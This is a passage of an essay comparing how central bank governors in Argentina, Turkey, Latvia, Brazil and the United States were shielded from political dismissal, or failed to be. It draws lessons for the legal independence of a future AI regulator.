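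Redrado could defend his refusal by citing the bank's single goal and a list of things it was forbidden to do. After 2012, a governor who refused the Treasury would have had to explain why stable prices mattered more than jobs, and the government could have answered that its own policies settled the question. Having several goals doesn't by itself make resistance impossible, since the Fed has two. The clause tying the bank's goals to government policy probably did more damage. An AI regulator required to promote both safety and investment "in line with government policy" would have the same difficulty refusing a minister.

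It is harder to say how much inflation the charter caused. It stayed in force under governments of different parties, and in 2023 prices rose by 211%. President Javier Milei, who took office that December, cut spending until the budget was in surplus. Debre (2026) reports in *Argentina bans its central bank from printing money for the government* that annual inflation fell from nearly 300% in early 2024 to 33% in October 2026. The 2012 charter remained law throughout this decline. It made it easy for a government to finance a deficit with new money, but Milei's government no longer had a deficit to finance.

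In 2017 Fernández's opponent and successor, Mauricio Macri, removed a central bank director whose term ran until 2019, using the same article of the bank's charter that she had used against Redrado (La Nación's *El Gobierno removió por decreto al último director kirchnerista del BCRA*). Seven people ran the bank between Redrado's departure and December 2023, and none served a full six-year term.

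On 26 November 2026 Congress reversed the 2012 reform by 141 votes to none, with 99 abstentions. The new law again makes protecting the peso's value the bank's primary mission and bans it from lending to any level of government. Milei had proposed requiring two-thirds of both houses to remove the governor. Under the final text, a president needs a specified cause and the votes of 37 of the 72 senators (La Prensa's *Diputados convirtió en ley la reforma de la Carta Orgánica del Banco* (2026)). This protects the governor less than Milei's proposal would have, but more than the advice Fernández could ignore in 2010. Debre notes that Argentina has probably slipped into recession and that Milei faces an election within a year, so the rule may be tested soon.

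### Turkey: the decrees of 2018 and three dismissals

Turkey's cabinet used to appoint the central bank governor for a five-year term. On 9 July 2018, the day Erdoğan was due to begin a new term under a constitution that gave the president far more power, the government removed the five-year term from the central bank law, along with the requirement that deputy governors have ten years' experience (Free Malaysia Today's *Turkey removes clause on five-year term for central bank governor* (2018)). Other decrees moved the cabinet's powers over the bank to the president and let him appoint the governor for four years. He also merged the treasury and finance ministries and put his son-in-law in charge of the merged ministry (Hürriyet Daily News' *President to appoint central bank governor for 4 year period*).

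The bank still resisted Erdoğan at first. In September 2018, as the lira collapsed, Governor Murat Çetinkaya raised the main interest rate from 17.75% to 24%, hours after Erdoğan had publicly called for a cut. Erdoğan dismissed him ten months later. The decree gave no reason (Arab News, *Turkey sacks central bank governor*, 2019), but Erdoğan later told his party's MPs that Çetinkaya had refused to lower rates.

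In the table, inflation is the official annual rise in consumer prices for the latest complete month, and exchange rates are approximate.

| Date | Governor and event | Policy rate | Inflation | Lira per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2018 | Çetinkaya; decrees change the law | 17.75% | 15.4% | 4.7 |
| 6 July 2019 | Erdoğan dismisses Çetinkaya | 24% | 15.7% | 5.6 |
| 7 November 2020 | Erdoğan dismisses Uysal | 10.25% | 11.9% | 8.5 |
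| 20 March 2021 | Erdoğan dismisses Ağbal | 19% | 15.6% | 7.2 |
| 31 December 2021 | Kavcıoğlu, after four cuts | 14% | 36.1% | 13.3 |
| 31 October 2022 | Kavcıoğlu; inflation peaks | 10.5% | 85.5% | 18.6 |
| 31 May 2023 | Kavcıoğlu, just after the election | 8.5% | 39.6% | 20.7 |
| 31 December 2023 | Erkan, after seven increases | 42.5% | 64.8% | 29.5 |

Someone who lent 100 lira for a year at 16% in October 2021 got back 116 lira, which bought only what 63 lira had bought a year earlier. Borrowers gained at lenders' expense, as they had in Germany in 1923, though on a much smaller scale.

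Murat Uysal, Çetinkaya's deputy and successor, cut the rate by 4.25 points at his first meeting and kept cutting until it reached 8.25% in May 2020. Çetinkaya's dismissal did not frighten every later governor into keeping rates low. Naci Ağbal took over in November 2020, when the bank had used up much of its foreign currency defending the lira and Erdoğan was briefly willing to accept higher rates. Ağbal raised the rate from 10.25% to 19% in four months, and the lira recovered from 8.5 to 7.2 to the dollar. Erdoğan dismissed him two days after the last increase.

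Erdoğan then chose Şahap Kavcıoğlu, who had argued for lower rates in a newspaper column. Like Fernández, he mostly got his way by picking people who already agreed with him. Fear may also have mattered, but it is hard to observe. Investors also learned from the dismissals that a rate increase might last only until the president lost patience, and no successor could undo that. A governor would then probably need a higher rate to get the same result.

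### Pandemic, energy prices or politics

Turkey's troubles overlapped with the pandemic and then with the energy shock after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the table alone proves little about political pressure.

The pandemic explains only some of Uysal's rate cuts. Most central banks cut rates in the spring of 2020, but 13.25 of his 15.75 percentage points of cuts came before the virus reached Turkey in March. Inflation was falling when he started, which justified some of the cuts, but he kept cutting after it had returned to about 12% by January 2020.

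Ağbal's dismissal is cleaner evidence because it happened over a weekend without other big economic news. When trading resumed on Monday, the lira fell as much as 15% against the dollar.

The effect of the energy shock is harder to separate out, since Turkey imports nearly all its oil and gas. But between September and December 2021, Kavcıoğlu cut the rate from 19% to 14% while inflation was rising, and the lira fell from about 8.6 to 13.3 to the dollar. Inflation had reached 36% before Russia invaded Ukraine. From 2021 to 2022, the average dollar price of oil rose by roughly 42%, and the average price of a dollar in lira rose by about 87%. Oil therefore cost Turks around 2.7 times as much in lira, compared with 1.4 times if the lira had held steady. This calculation may understate the effect of the energy shock, because natural gas prices rose more than oil prices and expensive energy imports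 also weakened the lira.

Inflation peaked at about 18% in Poland, which is also a large energy importer and borders Ukraine. Turkey had entered 2021 with inflation roughly 12 points higher than Poland's, so its inflation could plausibly have peaked at around 30% even if its central bank had been free to raise rates. It actually peaked at 85.5%. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that monetary policy accounts for more than half of Turkey's peak.

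### The governments' case

In May 2018 Erdoğan told Bloomberg that the president should have influence over monetary policy because voters would hold him responsible for its results. This is a serious argument, since a central banker who causes a recession does not have to win an election afterwards. Erdoğan also believed that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think roughly the opposite. From late 2021 his government presented low rates and a cheap lira as a way to raise exports, investment and employment.

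Some of that happened, as the economy grew by about 11% in 2021 and more than 5% in 2022, and exports rose from $225 billion to $254 billion. But imports rose much faster, and the trade deficit more than doubled to about $110 billion. Higher energy prices accounted for around half of the increase in imports. Wages and savings lost value until the government raised the minimum wage by 55% in January 2023.

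Fernández's government argued in the 2009 decree that the reserves were earning less than 0.5% a year and that holding too many of them cost the country about 1% of GDP. It said that using some to repay debt would let Argentine companies borrow more cheaply, and in one of the March 2010 decrees it published figures meant to prove this. According to the decree, the fund had reduced "country risk," the extra interest that lenders demand from a government they distrust, from 10.62 percentage points to 6.60, and the lawsuits had then raised it to 8.26.

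The figures don't support the claim. They start from 30 June 2009, more than five months before Fernández created the fund, and investors worldwide were buying risky bonds in those months. The later rise coincided with the lawsuits, but also with the governor's dismissal and with a debt crisis in southern Europe that the government mentioned in the same decree.

Both presidents won re-election, Fernández in October 2011 with 54% of the vote and Erdoğan in May 2023 with 52%, seven months after inflation peaked. Many things decide elections, but both results weaken Erdoğan's argument that voters will hold a president to account for monetary policy.

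Erdoğan abandoned the policy within weeks of winning. He appointed Mehmet Şimşek, a former investment bank economist, as finance minister and Hafize Gaye Erkan as governor. In July he also replaced the deputy governors, a change economists welcomed (Bianet). Erkan raised the interest rate from 8.5% to 42.5% by December, and her successor took it to 50% in March 2024. Annual inflation reached another peak, of 75%, that May, largely because the lira had fallen further and taxes had risen. It dropped to 44% by the end of the year.

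Erdoğan used his power of appointment first to end high interest rates and later to restore them, so even the recovery depended on his continuing to want it. In June 2024 Turkey's constitutional court struck down parts of the 2018 decree that had let him dismiss governors, though one of his advisers said he could still dismiss them (Central Banking's *Turkish court challenges president over governor dismissals*). The ruling came six years after an opposition party brought the case, and by then Erdoğan had dismissed all three governors.

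## Rules that held: Latvia 2018–2019 and Brazil 2021–2025

The EU's highest court overturned the suspension of Latvia's central bank governor in twelve months, while Turkey's constitutional court took six years to reach its ruling. In Brazil, the central bank governor served his full term even though President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had inherited him, attacked him for two years.

### Latvia: a governor barred from his own bank

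In February 2018 Latvia was in a banking crisis. The US Treasury had just accused ABLV, one of the country's largest banks, of money laundering, and customers were withdrawing their deposits. That weekend Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, who had run the central bank since 2001. Investigators suspected him of taking a bribe to help Trasta Komercbanka, a private bank that later lost its license. When they released him on 19 February, they barred him from doing his job and from leaving the country without permission. A court in Riga rejected his appeal within four days.

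Latvia uses the euro, so its central bank governor also sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. The council would not be very independent if any member country could suspend one of its members at will, so the ECB's statute, which has the force of an EU treaty, protects national governors. Article 14.2 requires a governor's term to last at least five years and allows a country to remove its governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job.

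People who think a national decision breaks EU law normally have to sue in a national court, which may then ask the EU Court of Justice what the law means. Article 14.2 lets a governor go straight to the EU court (Smits 2020, *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*). The ECB's Governing Council has the same right, so a case can go ahead even if the governor doesn't sue. Rimšēvičs sued in March 2018 and the ECB followed in April.

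Latvia had a reasonable defense. It argued that it had not removed the governor, since only parliament could do that. Investigators had suspended him to protect their inquiry, and his deputy, who had the same legal guarantees, could do the work in the meantime. Latvia also argued that a central bank's independence does not put its governor above the criminal law.

The court accepted that a governor has no criminal immunity under Article 14.2, but it treated the suspension as a removal. Even a temporary ban can put pressure on a governor, particularly if the authorities may lift it depending on how he behaves. A government could also impose one temporary ban after another. Latvian law allowed Rimšēvičs's ban to last 22 months, until his term was due to end in December 2019.

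According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), the judges asked whether there were "sufficient indications" that the governor had committed serious misconduct, without deciding whether he was guilty. The ECB had wanted to require a conviction before a suspension, except in exceptional circumstances. The court thought a suspension might be necessary sooner, for example to stop a governor from obstructing an investigation. US courts have considered a similar question since 2025, when President Trump tried to dismiss a Fed governor over allegations that no court had tested.

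Latvia failed even the looser test. It first withheld its files as confidential. When the court's president asked for the documents behind the decision, Latvia handed over 44, and none contained evidence of a bribe. The court annulled the ban on 26 February 2019.

Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the judges, had thought they could only declare the ban unlawful and leave Latvia to lift it, and the ECB had asked for no more than that. The judges disagreed because a declaration would have left the governor dependent on the national authorities to enforce it. The process was still slow. In July 2018 an interim order let Rimšēvičs name a substitute for the Governing Council, but he was out of office for a year of his six-year term.

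### The conviction that followed

Rimšēvičs returned to work and served until his term ended in December 2019. Prosecutors continued their case, and the EU court later ruled that he was not immune from prosecution, as reported in Central Banking's *Former Latvian governor must face prosecution, court rules*. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentence on 1 September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). He denies the charges.

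The Latvian newspaper site LA.LV gives the prosecution's account in *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča*. In 2010 a Trasta shareholder offered Rimšēvičs, the central bank governor, a paid holiday in Kamchatka in return for help with the agency that supervised banks. In 2012 Rimšēvičs asked for €500,000 for more help, with €250,000 in advance. He received only the advance because he did not manage everything Trasta wanted.

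The conviction doesn't show that the EU court was wrong in 2019, because Latvia had given it no evidence to support the accusations. There were also obvious reasons to doubt the two people who started the case. They represented a bank that had lost its license, said they had paid the bribes themselves, and escaped prosecution by coming forward. But because of the judgment, a man whom two courts have since found guilty of bribery went back to helping set interest rates for some 340 million people.

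Latvia might have avoided this by showing the court better evidence, though it may not have had any yet, or may not have wanted Rimšēvičs to see it before his trial. A law could address the second problem by letting judges read such evidence in private. The head of an AI regulator would deal with companies far richer than Trasta, so the rules for that post need to allow suspension on evidence, well before a conviction.

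The Latvian case is a fairly weak test of political pressure. Latvia gave up setting its own interest rate when it joined the euro, and its governor was one member of a council of about 25, so the government had little to gain from a more obedient governor. The route to the EU court is also unusual. Smits knew of no other treaty provision like it, so the heads of national authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act would probably have to start in their own courts.

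### Brazil: the calendar of 2021

Brazil had tried fixed terms before. The 1964 law that created its central bank gave governors six-year terms, a year longer than the president's, but the first governor lost his post early in 1967 anyway. Campos Neto, whose own term as governor the new law would protect, recounted this in his *Speech on Autonomy Law Enactment* (2021). From 1974 until the 2021 autonomy law, presidents could legally dismiss governors at any time.

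President Jair Bolsonaro signed the new law on 24 February 2021 (text in Congresso em Foco, 2021). It makes stable prices the central bank's fundamental goal. The bank must also look after the financial system, smooth out booms and slumps and encourage full employment, but only if this does not endanger the first goal. This ranking gives a governor who refuses a minister's request a much better legal argument than Argentina's 2012 charter did. A council of two ministers and the governor sets the inflation target, and the bank alone decides how to reach it.

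A governor and eight directors run Brazil's central bank and set its interest rate. The president nominates them for four-year terms and the Senate approves them. Two directors' terms begin in each year of a president's term, and the governor's begins in the third. A new president therefore has two appointees in the first year, four by the start of the second, and a majority only in the third.

The president can dismiss a governor who falls seriously ill, is convicted of certain offenses, or shows "proven and recurrent" poor performance. For poor performance, the council that sets the target must also propose the dismissal, and 41 of the 81 senators must approve it. The law has no rule for suspending a governor under investigation, and a conviction counts only if it is final or comes from a panel of judges. Unless a criminal court intervened, a Brazilian governor in Rimšēvičs's position might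 have stayed in office until an appeal court ruled, which in his case took more than eight years.

### Lula and Campos Neto

Lula took office in January 2023, when the interest rate was 13.75% and inflation a little under 6%. Ayres and Caram (2023) reported that he called the rate "shameful" and blamed it for holding back growth. He could do little about the governor, Roberto Campos Neto, whose term ran until the end of 2024. The table shows the committee's decisions as Lula's appointees replaced Bolsonaro's.

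| Meeting | Lula's appointees | Decision | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 0 of 9 | No change | 13.75% |
| May 2024 | 4 of 9 | Cut of 0.25 points, by five votes to four | 10.5% |
| June 2024 | 4 of 9 | No change, unanimous | 10.5% |
| June 2025 | 7 of 9 | Increase of 0.25 points | 15% |
| November 2025 | 7 of 9 | No change, unanimous | 15% |
| March 2026 | All | Cut of 0.25 points | 14.75% |

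The rate fell by 3.25 points between August 2023 and May 2024, but inflation had fallen too, so the cuts are not good evidence that Lula's pressure worked. In May 2024 the members' votes split exactly according to which president had appointed them. All four of Lula's directors voted to cut by half a point, according to MNI's *Copom Signals End of Easing Cycle, Not Pause*. They had a good reason, since the previous meeting had signaled a cut of that size. Even so, if Lula had been free to replace one of the other five members, the half-point cut would probably have won.

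The day before the next decision, Lula said that Campos Neto took a political side and was working to harm the country, Brasil de Fato reported. All nine members, including the four Lula had appointed, then voted to stop cutting interest rates. The vote calmed investors who feared that Lula's next appointees would tolerate more inflation, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

Lula had said that things would get better once he could choose a governor. He chose Gabriel Galípolo, who had been deputy finance minister in his government and then a director of the bank. Galípolo took over on 1 January 2025, and by June the rate was 15%, its highest since July 2006 (Agência Brasil 2025). The committee had announced some of the increases in December 2024, while Campos Neto still led it, but under Galípolo it raised the rate further and then kept it at 15% for nine months. In November 2025, with inflation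 at about 4.5%, the rate was some 10.5 points above it, compared with about eight points when Lula called the rate shameful.

Lula's appointees may have read the economy the same way Campos Neto did. They may also have felt they had to prove they weren't taking orders, which a governor with no ties to Lula would not have needed to do. Their fixed terms would have protected them in either case, so we can't tell from the record how much the law contributed.

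In March 2026, seven months before an election, the committee cut its interest rate for the first time in nearly two years. The Rio Times reported that by April an oil shock had pushed inflation forecasts to 4.71%, above the top of the permitted range. The cut could be seen as a favor to Lula, but a small one, because the rate was still about ten points above forecast inflation.

In the election's first round on 4 October, Bolsonaro's son Flávio won 47% of the vote and Lula 45%, according to Harrison and Leme's *Poll Tracker* (2026). The winner of the 25 October runoff will take office in January 2027, and the central bank governor's term runs until the end of 2028.

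Empty seats could weaken the appointment calendar, though. The Banco Central do Brasil's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Monetary Policy Committee* (2026) list seven members present in June, apparently because nobody had filled two seats whose terms ended in December 2025. If those seats are still empty in January, the next president could fill four of the nine seats within about two months of taking office, twice as many as the law intended. A law for an AI regulator could set a deadline for nominations and let the legislature or the board choose if the president misses it.

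### Why Lula waited

Lula had few ways to remove Campos Neto. His Workers' Party had asked the Supreme Court to strike down the 2021 law, but the court upheld it that August. Repealing the law or dismissing Campos Neto for poor performance would each have needed 41 votes in the Senate. The Senate had passed the law by 56 to 12, and the Workers' Party held fewer than a dozen seats there. Inflation had been above the permitted range in 2021 and 2022, which gave Lula some grounds for dismissal, but removing a governor over high inflation would have been hard to reconcile with demanding lower interest rates.

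Lula's two ministers on the council could lawfully have outvoted the governor and raised the inflation target, which would have let the bank cut rates sooner. Lula complained that the target was too strict, but in February 2023 the council left it at 3.25%, as reported in Central Banking's *Brazilian president 'not interested in fighting' Campos Neto*. Something other than the rules must have stopped the ministers from raising it.

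Investors may have helped the rules hold. When Lula widened his criticism early that month, a swap contract reflecting the interest rates investors expected up to January 2027 rose by 0.17 points, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Brazil Swap Rates Rise as President Lula da Silva Expands Criticism*. This suggests his attacks were making borrowing more expensive, though investors were already worried about his budget and one day's trading is weak evidence. Market pressure also restrains only leaders who care about it. The lira's fall after Ağbal's dismissal did not stop Erdoğan from getting the rate cuts he wanted.

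Habit may have mattered as much as the law. In his first two terms, from 2003 to 2010, Lula kept Henrique Meirelles as governor, though Meirelles often set high rates and Lula could have dismissed him at any time. The 2021 law gave Lula another reason to be patient, because he knew that Campos Neto would leave on 31 December 2024, halfway through Lula's own term. A government facing someone with a life term, like Havenstein, has no such date to wait for and more reason to break the rules.

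Latvia and Brazil could still borrow, and neither was in a deep recession. Brazil's unemployment rate was 5.6% in late 2025, according to LatinNews' *Brazil's central bank holds interest rates for third time* (2025). An ordinary recession might not strain the Brazilian law much, since slumps usually bring inflation down and the bank could cut rates without neglecting its main goal. A slump with high inflation would be harder. Brazil had one in 2015, when output fell by about 3.5% and prices rose by more than 10%, but at that time the president could still dismiss the governor at will. A separate rule, the constitution's ban on central bank loans to the Treasury, would constrain a government that could not sell its bonds. Changing that rule takes three-fifths of both houses of Congress.

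## The Federal Reserve under pressure, 2025–2026

Lula waited for Campos Neto's term to run out, but President Trump faced Fed governors with 14-year terms and tried to dismiss one. No president had tried this before, so no court had ruled on what "for cause" means in the Federal Reserve Act's provision for removing governors.

### Cheaper debt and a fourth seat

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Fed's main interest rate was between 4.25% and 4.5%. The Fed left it there until September, partly because officials expected his tariffs to raise prices. In July Trump wrote on social media that the rate was at least three points too high and that each point cost the government $360 billion a year.

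That figure is 1% of the whole federal debt, then about $36 trillion. It is too high because the government owed about a fifth of the debt to its own trust funds. Borrowing the rest at a rate one percentage point lower would eventually have saved around $290 billion a year, close to 1% of US GDP.

Trump had appointed two of the seven governors in his first term. In August 2025 another governor, Adriana Kugler, resigned a few months before her term ended, and Trump gave her seat to Stephen Miran, one of his economic advisers. One more seat would have given his appointees a majority on the board, though not on the twelve-member committee that sets interest rates.

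Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038. On 20 August William Pulte, head of the federal agency that oversees housing finance, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the Fed, Cook had borrowed $203,000 to buy a home in Michigan and, 14 days later, $540,000 for one in Georgia. Pulte alleged that she had claimed both as her main residence, which can bring a lower interest rate. Cook denies committing fraud. Within half an hour of Pulte's post, Trump called on her to resign, and on 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

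Cook sued three days later. On 9 September a judge ordered the Fed to let her stay, and on 15 September, the day before the rate committee met, an appeals court refused to suspend the order. She voted with the majority for a quarter-point cut, and only Miran, who wanted half a point, voted against it. Two more cuts by December brought the rate to between 3.5% and 3.75%. The job market was weakening, so the committee may well have cut rates even without pressure from Trump.

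### Powell's reply and Warsh's first vote

On 11 January 2026 Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, said in a video that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened him with criminal charges. The threat concerned his Senate testimony about the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. Powell called this a pretext and said the real reason was that the Fed had set interest rates on its own judgment rather than the president's preferences. He took the dispute to the public, as Eccles had in 1951, whereas Burns had kept quiet about Nixon's pressure in the 1970s. Several former Fed chairs and foreign central bankers took Powell's side.

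Trump nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor who had called for lower rates, to replace Powell when his term as chairman ended in May. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator on the committee that reviews Fed nominees, said he would not support any until the case against Powell was over. Republicans had a two-seat majority on the committee, so his opposition was enough to produce a tie. Tillis had already announced his retirement, which left Trump little to threaten him with. In March a federal judge threw out the subpoenas, in April prosecutors closed the investigation, and in May the Senate confirmed Warsh. Powell kept his separate seat as a governor, as Eccles had in 1948.

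In June the committee voted 12–0 against the cut that Trump wanted. Warsh and the other governors Trump had appointed voted with the rest, much as Lula's directors had in June 2024. The oil shock in the spring before the Fed's vote, which also raised inflation forecasts in Brazil, had probably made a cut hard to defend, so the vote was not a severe test of members' willingness to defy Trump. Cook's seat did not decide the interest rate in June, since one different vote would have made the result 11–1.

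### Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on two dismissals, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions. The first case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

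The law favored Slaughter at the time. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had ruled that President Roosevelt unlawfully dismissed an FTC commissioner in the same way. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not exercise the president's power. Congress relied on that ruling for ninety years when it set up independent commissions.

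The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) by six votes to three and accepted the administration's case for presidential control. The administration's argument was that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person and requires that person to see that the laws are faithfully executed. It also held that nobody can do this alone and that a president can't answer for subordinates whom he can't dismiss. The framers considered a council and rejected it because, as Alexander Hamilton argued, shared power hides who is to blame. When the first Congress debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of departments, James Madison's view that the president could do so prevailed.

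Roberts added that the FTC plainly executes the law. It administers some 80 statutes, issues binding rules, takes companies to court and collects billions of dollars in penalties. He also doubted that independence from the president keeps agencies out of politics, because they then tend to depend more on Congress. Slaughter had proposed that courts allow any reasonable limit on dismissal. Roberts answered that Congress could then shield the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department.

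This is a serious argument, and it applies to AI. An official who can stop a company from releasing a product worth tens of billions of dollars has great power over other people's lives, and it is reasonable to want someone voters can remove to be responsible for that power. Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, finding the belief in neutral technical experts a bit "quaint," as quoted in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, which welcomes the ruling.

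Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on dismissal and that the Constitutional Convention never debated it. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes her objection that six justices had settled "one of the oldest debates in American history" by themselves. She also predicted "chaos," according to the ABA Journal. Law professor Gillian Metzger says in the same journal that the majority opinion's language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

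The accountability argument does not solve the flood-plain problem, because voters themselves may want a president to break the promise during a recession. The Court accepted that reasoning for only one institution.

### Trump v. Cook

In the second case, the government made an emergency request for the Court to suspend the order that kept Cook in office during her lawsuit. It argued that courts cannot review a president's finding of cause, that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is cause enough, and that a dismissed governor must stay out of office until the case ends. The Court rejected all three arguments by five votes to four, because accepting any one of them would in effect let a president dismiss governors at will.

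Cook won on a narrower point. In 1901 and 1903 the Court had written that an officer with a fixed term must get notice and a hearing before removal. Congress created the Fed in 1913, so Roberts presumed that it had legislated with that rule in mind. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. An exchange of documents could be enough, but the social media post demanding that she resign did not meet these requirements.

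The Court did not define "cause," but it set a "substantial" threshold. Judges must consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the president merely wants someone more agreeable in the job. Roberts reasoned that otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would vote with that risk in mind. The EU court had the same concern in the Latvian case, but it had seen the government's files, while the American judges had not seen the mortgage documents.

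Roberts distinguished the Fed from the FTC mainly by its history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, answered mostly to private shareholders. Hamilton thought mere suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit. In Roberts's account, the Fed continues this tradition. Private banks own its regional branches, whose representatives help set interest rates, and the Fed controls its own budget.

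Justice Clarence Thomas thought the historical comparison between the Fed and the early banks was wrong. Those banks issued no regulations and did not officially set monetary policy, whereas the Fed's board can fine banks a million dollars a day and ban people from the industry. By his account, the Fed's founders were copying Europe. Paul Warburg, who did much to design the Fed, called Germany's Reichsbank "the most perfect organization of its kind" in 1907, sixteen years before the mark collapsed. Thomas also pointed out that many other statutes explicitly require a hearing and this statute does not.

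Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the Court had held the case for more than 280 days and then decided questions the lower courts had barely touched. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception. She also objected that the Court had ruled on whether the Fed's protection is constitutional, since the government had conceded the point and nobody had argued it.

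Lawyers disagree about whether the Court ruled on the constitutional question. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes from the concession that the Court considered no constitutional challenge. But Roberts answered Thomas's challenge at length and wrote of "upholding the constitutionality" of the Fed's structure. The ruling is probably binding, though a later Court that wanted to reconsider it could cite Barrett's objection.

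### The second attempt

The Court noted that Trump could try again if he gave Cook notice and a chance to respond. In early October the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the charges, and Cook's lawyers called it "demonstrably biased," according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). The name probably comes from Roberts's opinion, which mentions a committee that President Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials. Roberts cited that committee as more than the law requires.

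The committee's members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom Trump chose to lead the agency that enforces employment discrimination law; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. The committee first summoned Cook to appear on 6 November. That day her lawyers and the Justice Department jointly asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). On 17 November her lawyer wrote that Cook would not take part in an unfair hearing, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration had already warned that it might hold her absence against her.

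The hearing is now set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). In early December Cook was still a governor. If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide whether three of his appointees can give her a fair hearing, and whether two mortgage applications from before she took office amount to cause for removal.

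### Which protections worked

Long terms did the most to protect the Fed's independence, because they limited how many seats Trump could fill. He filled one early only because Kugler resigned. Cook's fixed term also helped entitle her to a hearing, since the Court's rule covers officers with fixed terms and protection from dismissal.

The courts mattered most through their temporary orders. Cook stayed in office during the nine months the Supreme Court considered her case. Slaughter had also won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement in September 2025, and she was still out when it ruled against her in June 2026. Even if she had won, the FTC would have worked without her for more than a year. If a law protects officials but doesn't say who holds the office during a lawsuit, judges decide.

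Congress passed no law to help the Fed. Its help came from one retiring senator's vote on a closely divided committee, which is hard to rely on. Powell's colleagues helped by voting with the majority in June and supporting him in public, but they could do so safely because their own seats were secure.

The influence of markets is harder to assess. US share prices rose slightly on the day after Trump announced Cook's dismissal, so markets don't seem to have restrained him much, though investors may have expected the courts to stop him. Fear of a market panic did influence at least one judge. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, without whom Cook would have lost, wrote that he "would not risk destabilizing the U.S. economy" by leaving the Fed's status in doubt. It is difficult to imagine a judge writing that about an AI regulator, since shares in AI companies might well rise if a president dismissed its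 head.

### What is left for an American AI regulator

Congress can probably no longer protect the head of a federal AI regulator from dismissal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court regards issuing rules for private parties, judging cases within the agency and suing in the government's name as executive power. A regulator that could fine a developer or block a model would do at least one of these. Giving it a board instead of a single head would make no difference, since the FTC, the agency in *Slaughter*, had a board.

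Giving AI oversight to the Fed would not work. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it judges other agencies, but nothing in the 1790s resembles AI regulation.

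A body that only tests models and publishes results might still qualify for protection. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court let a commission whose members Congress had partly chosen gather and publish information, but not enforce the law. Congress could also place a testing body in the legislative branch, as it did with its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Such a body would need companies to cooperate, because forcing them to hand over a model would probably count as executing the law. In the United States, then, an AI safety institute could have stronger legal independence than an AI regulator.

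Congress still has other ways to protect the independence of a regulator with real powers. The Congressional Research Service lists several of the ones in the table, and their weaknesses come from what a president can still do.

| Device | What it does | How a president could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Lets senators reject a nominee or demand commitments first | Dismiss the head later and rely on an acting one |
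| Required qualifications | Keeps out people without relevant experience | Choose a qualified person who will do as asked |
| Board with a quorum or supermajority rule | Stops a few members from acting alone | Dismiss members until the board cannot act |
| Duties to report and give reasons | Make a change of policy visible and open to challenge in court | Appoint someone who will write a milder report |
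| Funding by levy | Keeps Congress from starving the regulator | Appoint someone who will not spend the money |
| State regulator | Puts the head beyond a president's power of dismissal | Ask Congress to override state law |

Two of these weaknesses have already shown up. After Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year and could not decide cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Fed, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024, but in February 2025 its acting head told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

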